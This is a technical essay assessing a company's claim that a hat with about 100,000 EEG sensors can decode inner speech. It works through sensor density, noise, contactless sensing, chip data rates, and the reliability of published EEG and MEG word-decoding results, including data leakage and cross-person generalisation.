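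The full array performed best in every comparison. Its advantage was 3–6 percent when the researchers used the strength of the brain's response at the flicker rate and gave each array its best settings for each person. In a separate analysis of the response over time, the advantage was larger for the fine checkerboards, which should produce the finest patterns in the visual cortex. This is some evidence that the extra electrodes recorded real detail and didn't just average away noise. The four sparse subsets also performed somewhat differently from one another despite having the same spacing and similar coverage, which supports the idea that a sparse array can miss the best spot.

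Earlier experiments pointed the same way but left more doubt. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Petrov and others in which a small four-by-four grid of electrodes over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, distinguished words from non-words more accurately than a conventional array. This task is closer to language than viewing checkerboards, but it is far easier than identifying which word someone has in mind. Robinson and colleagues also point out that the small grid may have happened to sit on a good spot, where a few ordinary electrodes might have done as well. They also cite Brodbeck and others, who found that 128 or 256 electrodes located the origin of epileptic seizures better than 32. Density therefore helped with the task Chhabra describes, finding where activity comes from, but the comparison went no higher than 256 electrodes.

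Ming, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used densely spaced electrodes to build a faster BCI. Users chose among 200 options by looking at one of five small crosses in one of 40 squares, each flickering at its own rhythm. The rhythm in the brain's response showed which square a person was watching, and small differences in its distribution over the scalp showed which cross. The researchers recorded 15 people using 66 electrodes at the back of a 256-channel cap, then repeated the decoding with the positions available on sparser caps.

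| Electrodes used | Average spacing on the cap | Correct after 0.1 seconds | Correct after 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31 mm | 29.7 percent | 70.8 percent |
| 21 | 31 mm | 43.1 percent | 81.4 percent |
| 32 | 28 mm | 48.5 percent | 84.3 percent |
| 66 | 18 mm | 53.8 percent | 87.0 percent |

Electrode density mattered most when the recording was short. With half a second of signal, going from 21 electrodes to 66 added less than 6 percentage points of accuracy. Going from 9 to 21 on the same cap had added more than 10, and that step covered more of the head without bringing the electrodes closer together. With only the 40 squares to tell apart, every arrangement exceeded 95 percent on recordings longer than 0.2 seconds, and the differences between arrangements were no longer significant. Extra electrodes helped when the choices differed in where the response appeared on the scalp,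 but added little when rhythm alone was enough to distinguish them.

Both experiments had advantages that a hat for inner speech lacks. A flickering screen drives a large group of cells at a known rhythm, so the researchers know when to look for a response and what it should look like. Ming and colleagues supported each volunteer's chin and forehead to limit muscle noise, and built a template of the response to each target from repeated recordings. Robinson and colleagues averaged trials together before analysing the flicker. Someone composing a message says each word only once, whenever they choose.

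Neither experiment tested spacings below 14 millimetres, twenty times the 0.7 millimetres implied by 100,000 evenly spread sensors, so the gains at 14 or 18 millimetres can't simply be extended to that spacing. Sabi could easily measure its own gain by recording inner speech with the whole cap, then decoding the same recordings with all the sensors and with one in 400. If the accuracy hardly changed, the extra sensors would be adding little.

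### Noise from sensors and noise from the brain

Every electrode and amplifier adds random noise. If each sensor's noise is independent of the others', averaging *N* sensors that record the same signal reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of *N*. Going from 256 sensors to 100,000, about 390 times as many, should therefore cut the noise about twentyfold. In Iivanainen and colleagues' simulation, an eighteenfold reduction raised the number of ripples above the noise from 40 to 105. Very dense sensing could thus help substantially even though neighbouring sensors record almost the same voltage.

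Combining 100,000 sensors might even recover some fine detail. Suppose a ripple with 10 millimetres between crests measures 100 microvolts at the cortex. By the formula above, it reaches the scalp at about 0.008 microvolts, far below the noise of a single good amplifier, which is around 1 microvolt. Combining 100,000 such amplifiers would reduce the noise to a few thousandths of a microvolt, making the ripple just detectable. This is the best case for Sabi, and the calculation leaves out the skull's effect on the signal.

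It also assumes that a sensor 1 millimetre wide is as quiet as a full-sized electrode. Part of a sensor's noise comes from the electrical resistance of its contact with the skin, which rises as the contact shrinks. In the simplest model, averaging 100 sensors of 1 square millimetre gives the same contact noise as one electrode of 100 square millimetres, so contact noise depends only on total area. An ordinary cap with 256 discs, each 1 centimetre across, covers about 200 square centimetres. Covering the whole top half of the head with tiny sensors would give about 2.5 times that area and reduce contact noise by a factor of 1.6 instead of 20. Noise from the amplifiers could still fall much further.

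Averaging reduces the brain's own background activity much less. While a person says a word silently, the rest of the cortex is still processing sights, sounds and plans, and the voltage from this activity reaches neighbouring sensors together. Iivanainen and colleagues simulated an array recording from a patch of motor cortex about 3 centimetres in radius. With sensor noise alone, the EEG carried 27 bits of information about the patch. When they added activity from the rest of the brain, with each outside source a tenth as strong as those in the patch, the figure fell to 12 bits, a loss that perfect sensors would not have prevented.

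Software can remove some background by comparing sensors, because activity from elsewhere forms a different pattern across the scalp. In the same simulation, the position of the sensors mattered more than their number. With background activity included, reaching 5 bits took about 200 sensors spread evenly over the head, but only about 40 placed to suit the patch. For inner speech, that would favour clustering sensors near the speech areas, many of which lie low on the side of the head. A beanie can cover those areas, but a baseball cap ends just above the ears, so moving to the cap may lose Sabi more information than removing some thousands of sensors would.

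A very dense cap would pick up much finer detail from muscles than from the brain, because muscle voltages don't have to cross the skull. Meaningful differences between sensors a millimetre or two apart would therefore be more likely to come from muscle than from cortex. Sabi could, however, use that detail to recognise muscle activity and subtract it.

### Fitting 100,000 sensors on a head

Suppose that the hat covers a hemisphere with a radius of 9 centimetres. Its area is 2π*r*², or about 509 square centimetres. Spread evenly, 100,000 sensors would have about half a square millimetre each, with their centres about 0.7 millimetres apart. For 256 sensors the distance would be about 14 millimetres. (Ming and colleagues' 256-channel cap had an average of 18, presumably because its electrodes extend further down the head.)

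New Atlas described each of Sabi's sensors as "smaller than a lentil", which hardly limits their size. The 1-millimetre footprint listed by Deep Tech Week is more useful. If it means 1 square millimetre, 100,000 sensors would cover 1,000 square centimetres, nearly twice the area of the hemisphere. Even 70,000 sensors, the lower figure reported in April, would cover 700 square centimetres. If it means a disc 1 millimetre across, 100,000 sensors packed as tightly as possible would cover about 866 square centimetres. A hemisphere with an area of 1,000 square centimetres would have a radius of 12.6 centimetres, so the head inside would be about 25 centimetres wide.

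The reported number of sensors, at the reported size, therefore would not fit in a single layer on an ordinary head, and Sabi has not publicly explained how it counts them. A beanie pulled down over the ears and neck has more room, but a baseball cap probably has less. Each sensor might contain several sensing points that Sabi counts separately, or the number might have been a design goal that the finished product will not reach.

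Sabi may instead be counting electrodes, with the hat recording from far fewer channels at once. The flexible brain implant with 65,536 electrodes has 64 for every simultaneous channel. At the same ratio, 100,000 electrodes would give about 1,560 channels. Spread over the hemisphere, these would be nearly 6 millimetres apart, close to the narrowest spacing that anyone has seriously proposed for EEG. Such a cap would be more plausible than one with 100,000 separate channels, but reading a changing selection of electrodes would lose most of the averaging that makes a large number attractive.

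### Sensing through hair

In a conventional EEG session, a technician parts the hair and fills the gap under each electrode with conductive gel. In a laboratory setup like this, Ming and colleagues kept the impedance of each contact (roughly, its electrical resistance) below 15,000 ohms. This preparation is impractical for everyday typing, so a consumer cap needs either dry electrodes that push through the hair or sensors that work without touching the skin. According to Bipsiq, Sabi has chosen the second approach.

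A contactless sensor forms a capacitor with the scalp. The scalp is one plate, a small piece of metal in the hat is the other, and hair and air separate them. A change in the scalp's voltage attracts or repels charge on the metal, and an amplifier registers this without current having to flow through the skin.

A smaller plate or a wider gap weakens the link. A plate of 1 square millimetre, held 1 millimetre from the scalp, has a capacitance of about 0.009 picofarads. At 10 cycles a second, within the range of ordinary brain rhythms, its impedance is nearly 2 trillion ohms, about a hundred million times the limit that Ming and colleagues set. The amplifier's own capacitance reduces the signal further. If that capacitance is 1 picofarad, less than 1 percent of the scalp voltage reaches the amplifier, and 30 microvolts become about a quarter of a microvolt.

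A plate of 1 square centimetre at the same distance would pass on nearly half of the signal. Averaging 100 of the small sensors would improve the signal-to-noise ratio only tenfold, and each starts with a signal about fifty times weaker, so with identical amplifiers the single large plate would have a ratio about five times better. Sabi could narrow this gap by designing amplifiers with a much lower capacitance, which is one good reason to make its own chip, but sensing without contact still favours larger sensors than a count of 100,000 allows.

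*Dry and Noncontact EEG Sensors for Mobile Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Chi, 2011) compared wet, dry and contactless electrodes in a wireless BCI that responds to flickering targets. The contactless electrodes used a custom circuit to avoid three problems in earlier designs: low input impedance, high noise and difficult biasing. Biasing is needed because an amplifier's input leaks a tiny current, and the charge slowly builds up until the amplifier stops working properly. A resistor can drain the charge, but it can also weaken the signal and add noise. The results suggested that dry electrodes could be fully usable for wireless BCIs. However, the flickering targets produced a strong, repeatable signal, so they were a much easier test than inner speech would be.

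Movement is harder to deal with than hair. Hats rub against hair and build up static electricity. If there is 1 volt across a 1-millimetre gap and the charge stays put, widening the gap by a thousandth of a millimetre changes the voltage by a thousandth of a volt, which is more than thirty times the size of a 30-microvolt brain signal. Walking, chewing or raising the eyebrows would move the hat much more than a thousandth of a millimetre. Because the whole hat moves together, many of its sensors pick up the error at the same time, and averaging their readings leaves much of it in place.

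Physics World's *Tiny sensor creates a stable, wearable brain–computer interface* describes a microscale sensor that let people control external devices by thought even during intense motion. But that sensor was fixed to the scalp, which removes the changing gap that makes contactless sensing so sensitive to movement. Sabi would still have to show that its own sensors work on someone who is walking.

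### What the custom chip has to do

The hat's electronics have to amplify signals of a few microvolts or less, suppress the hum that the body picks up from mains wiring, and digitize the result. Measuring 100,000 channels 250 times a second at 16 bits per measurement would produce 400 megabits a second before compression, or 180 gigabytes an hour. A Bluetooth connection carries a few megabits a second. With 256 channels, the rate would be about 1 megabit a second, so ordinary wireless EEG devices don't have this problem.

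Power is just as limited. If each channel used only 10 microwatts, 100,000 of them would draw a watt, not counting the power needed to transmit the data. Running them for ten hours would take a battery not much smaller than a phone's, and they would release heat next to the wearer's head. In *Containing errors in computations for neural sensing*, Boring, Kelly and colleagues also identify circuit volume and energy use as obstacles to ultra-dense EEG. General-purpose parts would hardly be adequate, and Sabi's sensors use application-specific chips, which are designed for a single job.

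Boring and colleagues examine hierarchical referencing, one way to save energy. The skull blurs the brain's electrical signals, so neighbouring sensors record nearly the same voltage. A circuit can measure the small differences between them, which takes fewer bits than measuring each voltage in full. But software must then add up a series of differences to recover the voltage at any one sensor, and the errors add up too. Arranging the sensors in levels, with local groups that refer to a smaller number of shared points, keeps each series short.

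The chip could also average neighbouring sensors before sending any data. Averaging groups of 100 would reduce 100,000 sensors to 1,000 channels about 7 millimetres apart and cut the data to 4 megabits a second. This would lose little detail from the brain and reduce noise that is independent between sensors tenfold. The chip would need to exclude sensors that had lifted away from the head before averaging, because later software couldn't remove their signals from the group average. It would also need to update which sensors it excluded as the hat moved.

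## How well words can be decoded from outside the head

Sabi's third premise is that a decoder can turn the signal at the scalp into words. Researchers have attempted this with EEG since at least 2009, and their published scores range from chance to almost 100 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how they ran and scored the tests, so the results mean little without knowing something about the procedure.

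### One trial, from cue to score

In *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora* (2026), Suva, Sajin and colleagues applied the same procedure to three public collections of recordings. The largest is Thinking Out Loud, by Nieto and colleagues, in which ten people silently said the Spanish words for "up", "down", "left" and "right".

A trial starts with a cue that tells the volunteer which word to say, and 128 electrodes record what follows. Software then removes mains hum and keeps only activity between 4 and 40 cycles a second, where the researchers expect the useful signal to be. It also splits the recording into components and drops those that look like blinks. It then cuts out a 2.5-second window, starting when the volunteer should begin to imagine the word. At 256 measurements a second from each electrode, the window holds about 82,000 numbers. Each person contributed only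 about 200 windows.

The next step, feature extraction, reduces those numbers to a smaller set that might differ between words. Suva and colleagues' decoder learns filters for rhythms of different speeds and a weight for each electrode. It then summarises each quarter of a second by the filtered signal's average and its variance, which measures how widely the signal swings around that average. The variance is needed because a rhythm swings equally above and below zero, so if it doubles in size, its average stays at zero but its variance quadruples.

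Finally, the decoder gives each word a score *y* and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a word is e^*y* divided by the sum of e^*y* over all four words. If "up" scores 1.0, "down" 0.6, "left" 0.4 and "right" 0.2, the probabilities are 37, 25, 21 and 17 percent, and the decoder outputs "up". The researchers mark the output right if it matches the cue and wrong if it doesn't, regardless of its probability.

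### What a score has to beat

This decoder has a closed vocabulary of four words, so it outputs one of the four even if the volunteer thinks "banana" or nothing. Open-vocabulary tasks have no such list, but they differ greatly in difficulty. Some require the decoder to pick the right word from several hundred candidates that the experimenter supplies. Others require it to write the text without any candidates, as a keyboard replacement must. Yang and colleagues separate identifying a candidate, transcribing exact words and recovering meaning, and do not pool scores across these tasks, even though all three can produce text.

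Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four equally common words it is 25 percent, and with eight it is 12.5 percent. In ordinary text, some words are much more common than others. About one in twenty words in written English is "the", so a decoder that always output "the" would be right about 5 percent of the time without any brain signal. When word frequencies differ like this, researchers can estimate chance by shuffling the decoder's outputs among the trials and scoring them again.

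Luck can also raise scores in a small test. Someone guessing among four choices over 200 trials would average 25 percent correct, but would have about a 6 percent chance of scoring 30 percent or more.

Researchers often use five-fold cross-validation to keep training and test recordings apart. They divide a person's trials into five equal groups, or folds, train the decoder on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. The score is the average of the five results. This method fails if the training trials carry hidden information about the test trials, a problem called data leakage.

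Suppose a volunteer hears one of ten sentences, imagines it four times in a row, and then moves on to another. Suppose also that the recording contains no trace of the sentences but drifts slowly as the electrodes dry and the volunteer tires, so that trials recorded within the same half-minute resemble one another. If the researchers shuffle all the trials and put half of them in the training set, there is about a seven-in-eight chance that the training set includes at least one of the other three trials from a test trial's group, labelled with the same sentence. A decoder that matched each test trial to the most similar training trial would score almost 90 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance, without detecting any imagined speech. If the researchers instead kept each group of four together, in either the training set or the test set, the score would fall to about 10 percent.

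### Three public EEG collections

Suva and colleagues tested their decoder separately on each person's data, using five-fold cross-validation. The other two collections, BISpeech and SyncSpeech, use the same eight words: "child", "daughter", "father", "wife", "three", "four", "six" and "ten".

| Collection | Participants | Choices | Chance | Using the electrode signals | Using the better method for each person |
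|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Out Loud | 10 | 4 | 25% | 37.58% | 39.48% |
| BISpeech | 4 | 8 | 12.5% | 20.60% | 20.60% |
| SyncSpeech | 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 24.51% | 25.53% |

The headline scores in the last column, 39.48, 20.60 and 25.53 percent, use the better of two results for each person. The researchers decoded words from the electrode signals directly and also from an estimate of the activity in 20 brain regions, which they calculated from those signals and a standard model of the head. Which method worked better varied from person to person. Because the researchers chose the better result after seeing the test scores, the headline scores slightly overstate the decoder's accuracy.

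A more serious bias affects every score in the table. A decoder passes over its training data many times, changing a little each time, and Suva and colleagues recorded the best test score it reached during training. They acknowledge that this raises the results and say they kept the practice to stay comparable with earlier work.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. A fold of Thinking Out Loud contains about 40 trials, so the score of a decoder that only guesses varies by about 7 percentage points between sets of guesses. The best of five independent sets would average about 33 percent, and the best of ten about 35 percent. On the eight-word tasks, where a fold has 64 trials, the averages are about 17 and 19 percent. Successive versions of a decoder resemble one another, so nobody knows how many independent sets a training run is equivalent to. But the true margin over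 chance is probably much smaller than it appears in the table, and on BISpeech it may be close to zero. Training the decoder on shuffled labels and scoring it the same way would show how large the effect is.

Even taken at face value, the scores are far too low for typing. When the decoder only had to tell a family word from a number, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

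### Why a larger model did not help

Suva and colleagues compared ten decoders on the same recordings. The smallest had about 4,400 adjustable values and the largest, EEGPT, had 25 million. EEGPT's developers had already trained it on other EEG data. Nearly all the decoders scored 32 to 38 percent on the four commands in Thinking Out Loud and 17 to 27 percent on the eight-word tasks. EEGPT scored 35.5 percent on the four commands, slightly less than a network about one-eightieth its size.

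Across ten models from five design families, the larger ones did not outperform the smaller ones. They should have if the recordings contained plenty of information about the words that the smaller models were too simple to extract. Suva and colleagues conclude that signal quality and the amount of data limit the scores more than model size does.

The comparison cannot separate those two limits. With about 160 training trials per person, a large model has too few examples to learn anything subtle, even if the signal contains it. The decoders also shared the same uncertain labels and the same filter, which removed everything above 40 cycles a second. EEGPT was further limited because the researchers trained only a simple final layer and left its inner layers unchanged. Each decoder was scored at its best moment, so even decoders that were guessing would have had similar scores. The result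 is therefore evidence against the idea that a bigger model alone could make up for a small amount of EEG data, but it does not show how much could be decoded from a scalp signal with thousands of hours of data.

### Published scores above 80 percent

Suva and colleagues also list several earlier results with high accuracy, some of them from tasks easier than typing. Zhao and Rudzicz reported 80 to 91 percent in 2015, but their decoder chose between two categories of speech sound, so chance was 50 percent. Nguyen and others reported 95 percent for two words in 2018, but only for the best individual volunteers. Aguilar and Grullon reported 85 to 100 percent in 2025, also for two choices, with data from one person.

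Other scores look suspicious when compared with closely related results. Milyani and Attar reported 82.4 percent on the eight words of BISpeech, but a standard network in the same study reached only 36 to 38 percent. Abdalla and others reported 96 to 99 percent on four BISpeech words when they trained and tested the decoder on the same person, but 50 to 53 percent on people whose recordings were not in the training data. Suva and colleagues attribute the high scores to leakage or to overfitting, in which a decoder learns accidental features of its training data. They infer this from how far the scores exceed everyone else's, and did not rerun the original code. They accept the 50 to 53 percent as credible, which is puzzling because their own decoder scored only 37 to 39 percent on the four-word tasks, even in people whose recordings it had trained on.

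The winner of a 2020 international BCI competition scored 82.6 percent on five imagined words. Suva and colleagues set this result aside because a competition's test set is not comparable with cross-validation across several people. That difference in method neither explains the result nor shows that it is wrong. The result would be much stronger evidence if another team obtained it on recordings made on a different day.

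### Imagined digits in a MEG scanner

Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues took much more care to prevent leakage in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (November 2026). They recorded one man with a 306-channel MEG scanner while he imagined saying the digits from zero to nine, for 12,000 trials in twelve runs of 1,000 over two weeks. That is about 60 times as many trials as each person contributed to Thinking Out Loud. They trained their decoder on the first ten runs, used the eleventh to choose among versions of it, and kept the twelfth for the final test, so no test trial was recorded close in time to a training trial.

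The decoder named 22.6 percent of the digits correctly, against a chance level of 10 percent. When the researchers shuffled the answers 100,000 times, 99 percent of the shuffled scores were 12.2 percent or lower, so luck cannot explain the result. The decoder scored 26.8 percent on the eleventh run, which the researchers had used to choose it. The gap of about 4 points may partly reflect a difference between the two runs, but one would expect a decoder chosen by its score on one run to score lower on another.

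It is less certain that the decoder was reading inner speech. Each digit stayed on the screen for three-quarters of a second while the man imagined saying its name three times. The digits always appeared in the same typeface, white on black, so the decoder could have told them apart partly by the brain's response to their shapes.

To find which moments the decoder relied on, Kwon and colleagues scrambled the data in one short stretch at a time. Accuracy fell most when they scrambled the stretch around 242 milliseconds after the digit appeared, which they associate with retrieving a word from memory. They link smaller peaks in accuracy loss, at about 100 and 170 milliseconds, to seeing the digit and recognising its form, and later activity, from about 350 to 600 milliseconds, to meaning and sound. They present this sequence as evidence that the recordings follow the course of inner speech.

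The timing also suggests that the decoder's best result may have come from the man recognising the digit and recalling its name, rather than from inner speech. Mantegna and colleagues found that speech aloud started at 412 milliseconds. If inner speech starts about as late, the decoder peaked before the man had begun to say the digit in his head. The later activity may well include inner speech, but every trial combined seeing a digit with imagining its name, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the score. Presenting the digits by voice in the test run, or adding trials in which the man looked at a digit without naming it, would help separate the two.

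### Inner speech with no word on the screen

For his thesis, which he finished in 2023 and posted online in October 2025, Csaky designed an experiment that separated the two. Volunteers used five words that a patient might need: "help", "hungry", "tired", "pain" and "thirsty". They read a word and then repeated it silently at each of four crosses, a second apart. At other times, they chose a different word from the list, imagined it at four crosses, and pressed a button to report which it was. They saw only a cross while they imagined a word.

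Decoding from the MEG recordings of three people was at chance level, which was 20 percent. When Csaky decoded short stretches of time from the sensors over language areas, accuracy fluctuated and never rose above 24 percent. He also recorded himself in ten EEG sessions. Accuracy exceeded 25 percent in three of them, but no session was significantly better than chance after he corrected for testing ten.

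Csaky then trained one decoder on the three best sessions and reached 33 percent. The same method scored 23.2 percent when applied to all ten. The 33 percent result would have looked like a modest success on its own, but Csaky warns that selecting the best sessions may have inflated it.

Csaky's decoders could identify words that volunteers were silently reading, with accuracies of 30 to 40 percent. They relied mainly on sensors over the visual areas, and in one participant the most useful moment was about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared. Decoding failed when the word was not in view, which strengthens the doubt about the imagined digits. But Csaky's MEG recordings contained only about 2,000 trials of silent repetition from three people, compared with 12,000 from one man in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, so some of the difference could be due to the amount of data.

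### EEG turned into a voice

*EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (Park, Cho and Kim, 2025) reports a much more optimistic result. The researchers used 130 wet electrodes and trained a separate model for each volunteer. The model converted EEG into a spectrogram, a picture of how the pitch and loudness of speech change over time. A second program turned the spectrogram into sound, and a speech recogniser turned the sound into text. Imagined speech produces no sound to train on, so the researchers used recordings of the same volunteer saying the same items aloud.

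The word error rate for imagined speech was about 47 percent with two-second items and 43 percent with four-second sentences. The character error rates were about 27 and 25 percent. Each test used ten fixed items, such as "go to school" and "What time is it", all of which had appeared in training. The task was therefore closed-vocabulary, even though the output was a voice, and the model could do well by recognising which of the ten items it was and reproducing the matching sound. The same error rates on new sentences would be far better than any other result from scalp recordings of inner speech.

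The way the researchers split their data is also a problem. Volunteers imagined each item four times in a row, and the researchers then randomly assigned half the trials to training, a quarter to choosing the model and a quarter to testing. As in the example of leakage above, most test trials had the same words as a training trial recorded a few seconds earlier or later.

The results for speech aloud add to the suspicion that leakage produced the scores. Speaking moves the face, which should give the decoder strong muscle signals as well as brain signals. Yet with four-second sentences, the word error rate was 49 percent for speech aloud and 43 percent for imagined speech. A decoder that relied on slow drifts in the recording would do about equally well in both conditions. None of this proves leakage, but Park and colleagues could test for it by repeating the analysis on their existing recordings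 with every group of four kept together.

### Forty-nine hours of silent reading

Marquardt and colleagues have the best evidence that more data would help, although they studied reading, not inner speech. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for about 49 hours, a total of 240,141 word presentations, while 19 dry electrodes recorded the EEG. The decoder learned to match each stretch of EEG to a large language model's numerical representation of the word. It then ranked the words in a pool of 512 trials that it had not trained on. The researchers counted how often the right word was in its top ten and subtracted the score expected from shuffled answers.

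They trained hundreds of versions with different settings, and all of them scored above zero. One version, which could use the word itself but not its context, beat chance by 5.0 percentage points with a tenth of the training data and by 10.1 points with all of it. The gain rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off. Decoding improved for both rare and common words.

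A version that used the surrounding story did better, with a gain of 15.0 points, but part of that gain did not come from brain activity. The model also had each word's position in the passage, which helped because the language model's representations change gradually as a passage proceeds. With the position alone and no EEG, the gain was still 3.7 points. Few studies check for this kind of shortcut, and without the check its effect would have been mistaken for brain decoding.

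These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best settings on the same data used for scoring. The test passages were new to the decoder, but most of their words had appeared in training. The decoder also chose from candidates it was given, and placing a word in the top ten that way is much easier than typing it.

The result agrees with an experiment that Marquardt and colleagues cite, in which Sato and others recorded 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. Their decoder picked the right five-second segment out of 512 in 48.5 percent of cases, but its accuracy fell sharply with only about three hours of data. Reading aloud also produces strong muscle signals, which Sato and others had to take elaborate steps to remove.

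### Is reading a fair stand-in for inner speech?

Reading gives researchers reliable labels, and an interesting book keeps people attentive for longer than a series of crosses. There is also some evidence, beyond the overlap in Wandelt and colleagues' implant study, that reading and inner speech share a code in the brain. Parker Jones and Voets trained decoders on one person's silent reading and repetition in an MRI scanner, and the decoders could then identify speech sounds that the person imagined freely.

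Neither result came from scalp recordings. In those, the visual response to a printed word may mask the part of the signal that reading shares with inner speech. Ling and others decoded 80 written words from EEG, and their decoder was most accurate about 170 milliseconds after a word appeared. It tended to confuse words that looked alike rather than words with similar meanings.

Marquardt and colleagues varied the appearance of the words and also removed the four electrodes nearest the visual areas, which reduced the gain by about a third. The remaining two-thirds could still come from the visual cortex rather than language areas, because voltages from the visual cortex spread across the whole scalp. The researchers acknowledge that experiments with reading alone can't determine which areas are responsible. They plan to test whether a decoder trained on reading can recognise words that people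 hear, since hearing a word involves no printed shape.

Timing is another obstacle. When Marquardt and colleagues randomly shifted the training windows by up to a tenth of a second, the gain fell by 39 percent. The timing of a silently spoken word is usually more uncertain than that, so a decoder trained on reading might lose much of its accuracy on inner speech even if the brain represents words the same way in both. For now, reading data is reasonable for training inner-speech decoders, but a good score on reading is not evidence that a cap can decode inner speech.

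### Too little data or too weak a signal?

Marquardt and colleagues argue that a lack of data is holding EEG decoding back. They think Csaky's attempt failed because he had too little data, used only five words and could not check whether volunteers were doing the task. Csaky suspects that signals recorded outside the head may not capture inner speech adequately. Suva and colleagues also attribute the limit in their recordings to the signal, but they recommend larger datasets to overcome it.

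Suppose that two words produce different average signals at the scalp, and let *d* be the difference between them divided by the typical size of the noise in one trial. If the noise is normally distributed, the best possible decoder, given both exact averages, would tell the words apart with a probability of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 60 percent when *d* is 0.5 and 84 percent when *d* is 2.

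More training data helps a decoder estimate the two averages, which brings the score closer to this limit, but it cannot raise the limit because the signal from the wearer's next word will still be noisy. A weak signal also slows learning. If the difference between the words is half as large, the decoder needs about four times as many examples to estimate it equally well. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a small experiment whether a low score comes from too little data or too weak a signal. They can tell only by adding more data until the score levels off.

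For reading, the score was still rising after 49 hours, so the limit is higher than the results so far. Nobody has plotted a comparable curve for inner speech, though Csaky's ten EEG sessions come closest. For each of five words, he recorded roughly 1,400 one-second trials in which he chose the word himself and about as many in which he repeated one. Thinking Out Loud has only about 50 trials per word, yet even with many times more data, Csaky's score stayed near chance. This is fairly strong evidence that the signal an ordinary cap picks up is very weak, although his recordings varied from day to day and he could not verify what he was imagining in each trial.

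Even if the decoding of inner speech improved with data as steadily as the decoding of reading did, progress would be slow. The version of Marquardt and colleagues' decoder that did not use context gained about 5 points for every tenfold increase in data. Going from 10 points to 20 would take a hundred times as much data, or about 3,900 hours of training recordings. One person recording eight hours a day would need sixteen months to supply them.

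### What a denser cap might change

A denser cap could raise the limit itself. If it halved the noise, *d* would double, and a perfect decoder's accuracy on a pair of words would rise from 60 to 69 percent in the weaker example above. Extra sensors could halve the noise only if most of it came from the sensors and not from the rest of the brain.

None of these experiments used more than 306 sensors, so they can't rule out that a much denser cap would help. Suva and colleagues' decoder scored 37.6 percent on Thinking Out Loud with all 128 electrodes and 34.4 percent with 22 chosen ones. But they also trained the 22-electrode version differently, so the gap can't be attributed to density. Marquardt and colleagues used only 19 electrodes and think a denser array of wet electrodes might do better. They did not test this, and their decoder may have been picking up broad visual responses that a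 few electrodes are enough to detect.

The MEG results are more discouraging for Sabi. The skull blurs magnetic fields less than it blurs electrical signals, so a 306-channel scanner should record finer detail than an EEG cap. Csaky's results for reading were better with the scanner than with EEG, which suggests that a better signal helps, but his scanner results for inner speech were still at chance. Kwon and colleagues' results with digits leave open the possibility that a larger MEG experiment would succeed. But if a lack of fine spatial detail were EEG's main limitation, the scanner should have improved the inner-speech results at least somewhat.

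## Training one model on many people's brain recordings

Researchers who decode words from brain recordings made outside the head usually train and test a decoder on the same person. Sabi can't do that for its customers, because its training data doesn't include their brain recordings. Sabi's fourth premise is that a model trained on enough people will work for someone new with little or no preparation.

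### Why a decoder fails on the next person

The cortex folds differently in every head, which changes the voltage pattern on the scalp. When an active patch lies on the crown of a fold, its dipoles point at the skull and produce a single peak of voltage above the patch. In someone else, the same patch may lie on the wall of a fold, where its dipoles run parallel to the scalp and produce a positive area on one side and a negative area on the other. A decoder that has learned the first pattern may fail on the second, even though both people use the same region for the same word. Skulls also differ in thickness, so the signal is fainter and more blurred in some people. In inner speech, some people mostly say the words, while others mostly hear them.

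The same person's signals also change over time. If a hat sits a centimetre further back than it did yesterday, the pattern shifts by less than one sensor in a 256-channel cap, but by about 14 sensors in a cap with sensors 0.7 millimetres apart. The dense cap may still work better, because it records the pattern at enough points for software to realign it. Tiredness is harder to correct for, since it alters the brain's rhythms and makes people blink more.

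Practice also affects brain recordings. In *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev followed volunteers through several days of training on a visual task. The volunteers' estimated mental load fell from 0.90 to 0.64, their blinks became about a fifth longer, and the best model relied increasingly on signals from the front of the head. Sabi expects wearers to become faster as they get used to the hat, but their signals may also become less like those used to calibrate it.

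In one of the imagined-speech studies described earlier, accuracy fell by almost half on people outside the training data, although leakage may explain part of the drop.

### How much calibration a buyer would accept

Calibration can reduce these differences, but it requires labelled examples from the new wearer. Recording 50 words 20 times each, at three seconds per recording, would take 50 minutes. Recording every word a person might type would take too long, so a typing cap would have to calibrate on a sample of words and generalize to the rest. If the signals drift, the wearer might have to repeat some of the calibration each day.

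JoJo Platt, a consultant, told Wired that a consumer device must work out of the box. Taken literally, that standard allows no calibration. But phone owners accept a minute of setup to register a face or a fingerprint, so a short calibration session might not put buyers off.

Alljoined's *Toward accessible, real-time brain decoding* (2026) reports that the company's ENIGMA model, trained on a group of people, can adapt to a new person with little calibration. Pictures with a recognisable subject begin to appear after as little as 15 minutes of that person's EEG, whereas earlier models needed hours from each person. However, ENIGMA reconstructs images that people are looking at. These images produce a strong response in the visual cortex, and there is an exact record of which one was on the screen and when. Fifteen minutes of inner speech would give a decoder a weaker signal and less certain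 labels.

### How a brain foundation model works

*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 foundation models for brain recordings. Most first learn from unlabeled recordings, and engineers then adapt them to a task.

The engineers first put recordings from different laboratories into a common form by matching up the channels, filtering out interference and rescaling the voltages. They then cut each sensor's signal into pieces, so ten seconds from 64 sensors gives 640 one-second pieces. The software hides some of the pieces, perhaps half, and the model predicts them from the rest. The error is typically measured as the average squared difference between the predicted and real voltages. Training adjusts the model's internal values, or parameters, to reduce that error, repeating this over thousands of hours of recordings. Some models instead predict the strength of each frequency,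 or choose the best match from a learned dictionary of typical waveforms.

This stage needs no labels, so the model can learn from old recordings of sleep or epilepsy. It learns patterns that hold across people. For example, neighbouring sensors record similar voltages, a blink is strongest at the forehead, and a steady rhythm tends to continue. But these patterns may have little to do with words. If the part of the signal that differs between words has one-tenth the amplitude of the whole signal, it holds only 1 percent of the energy, and a model could predict the other 99 percent without learning that part at all.

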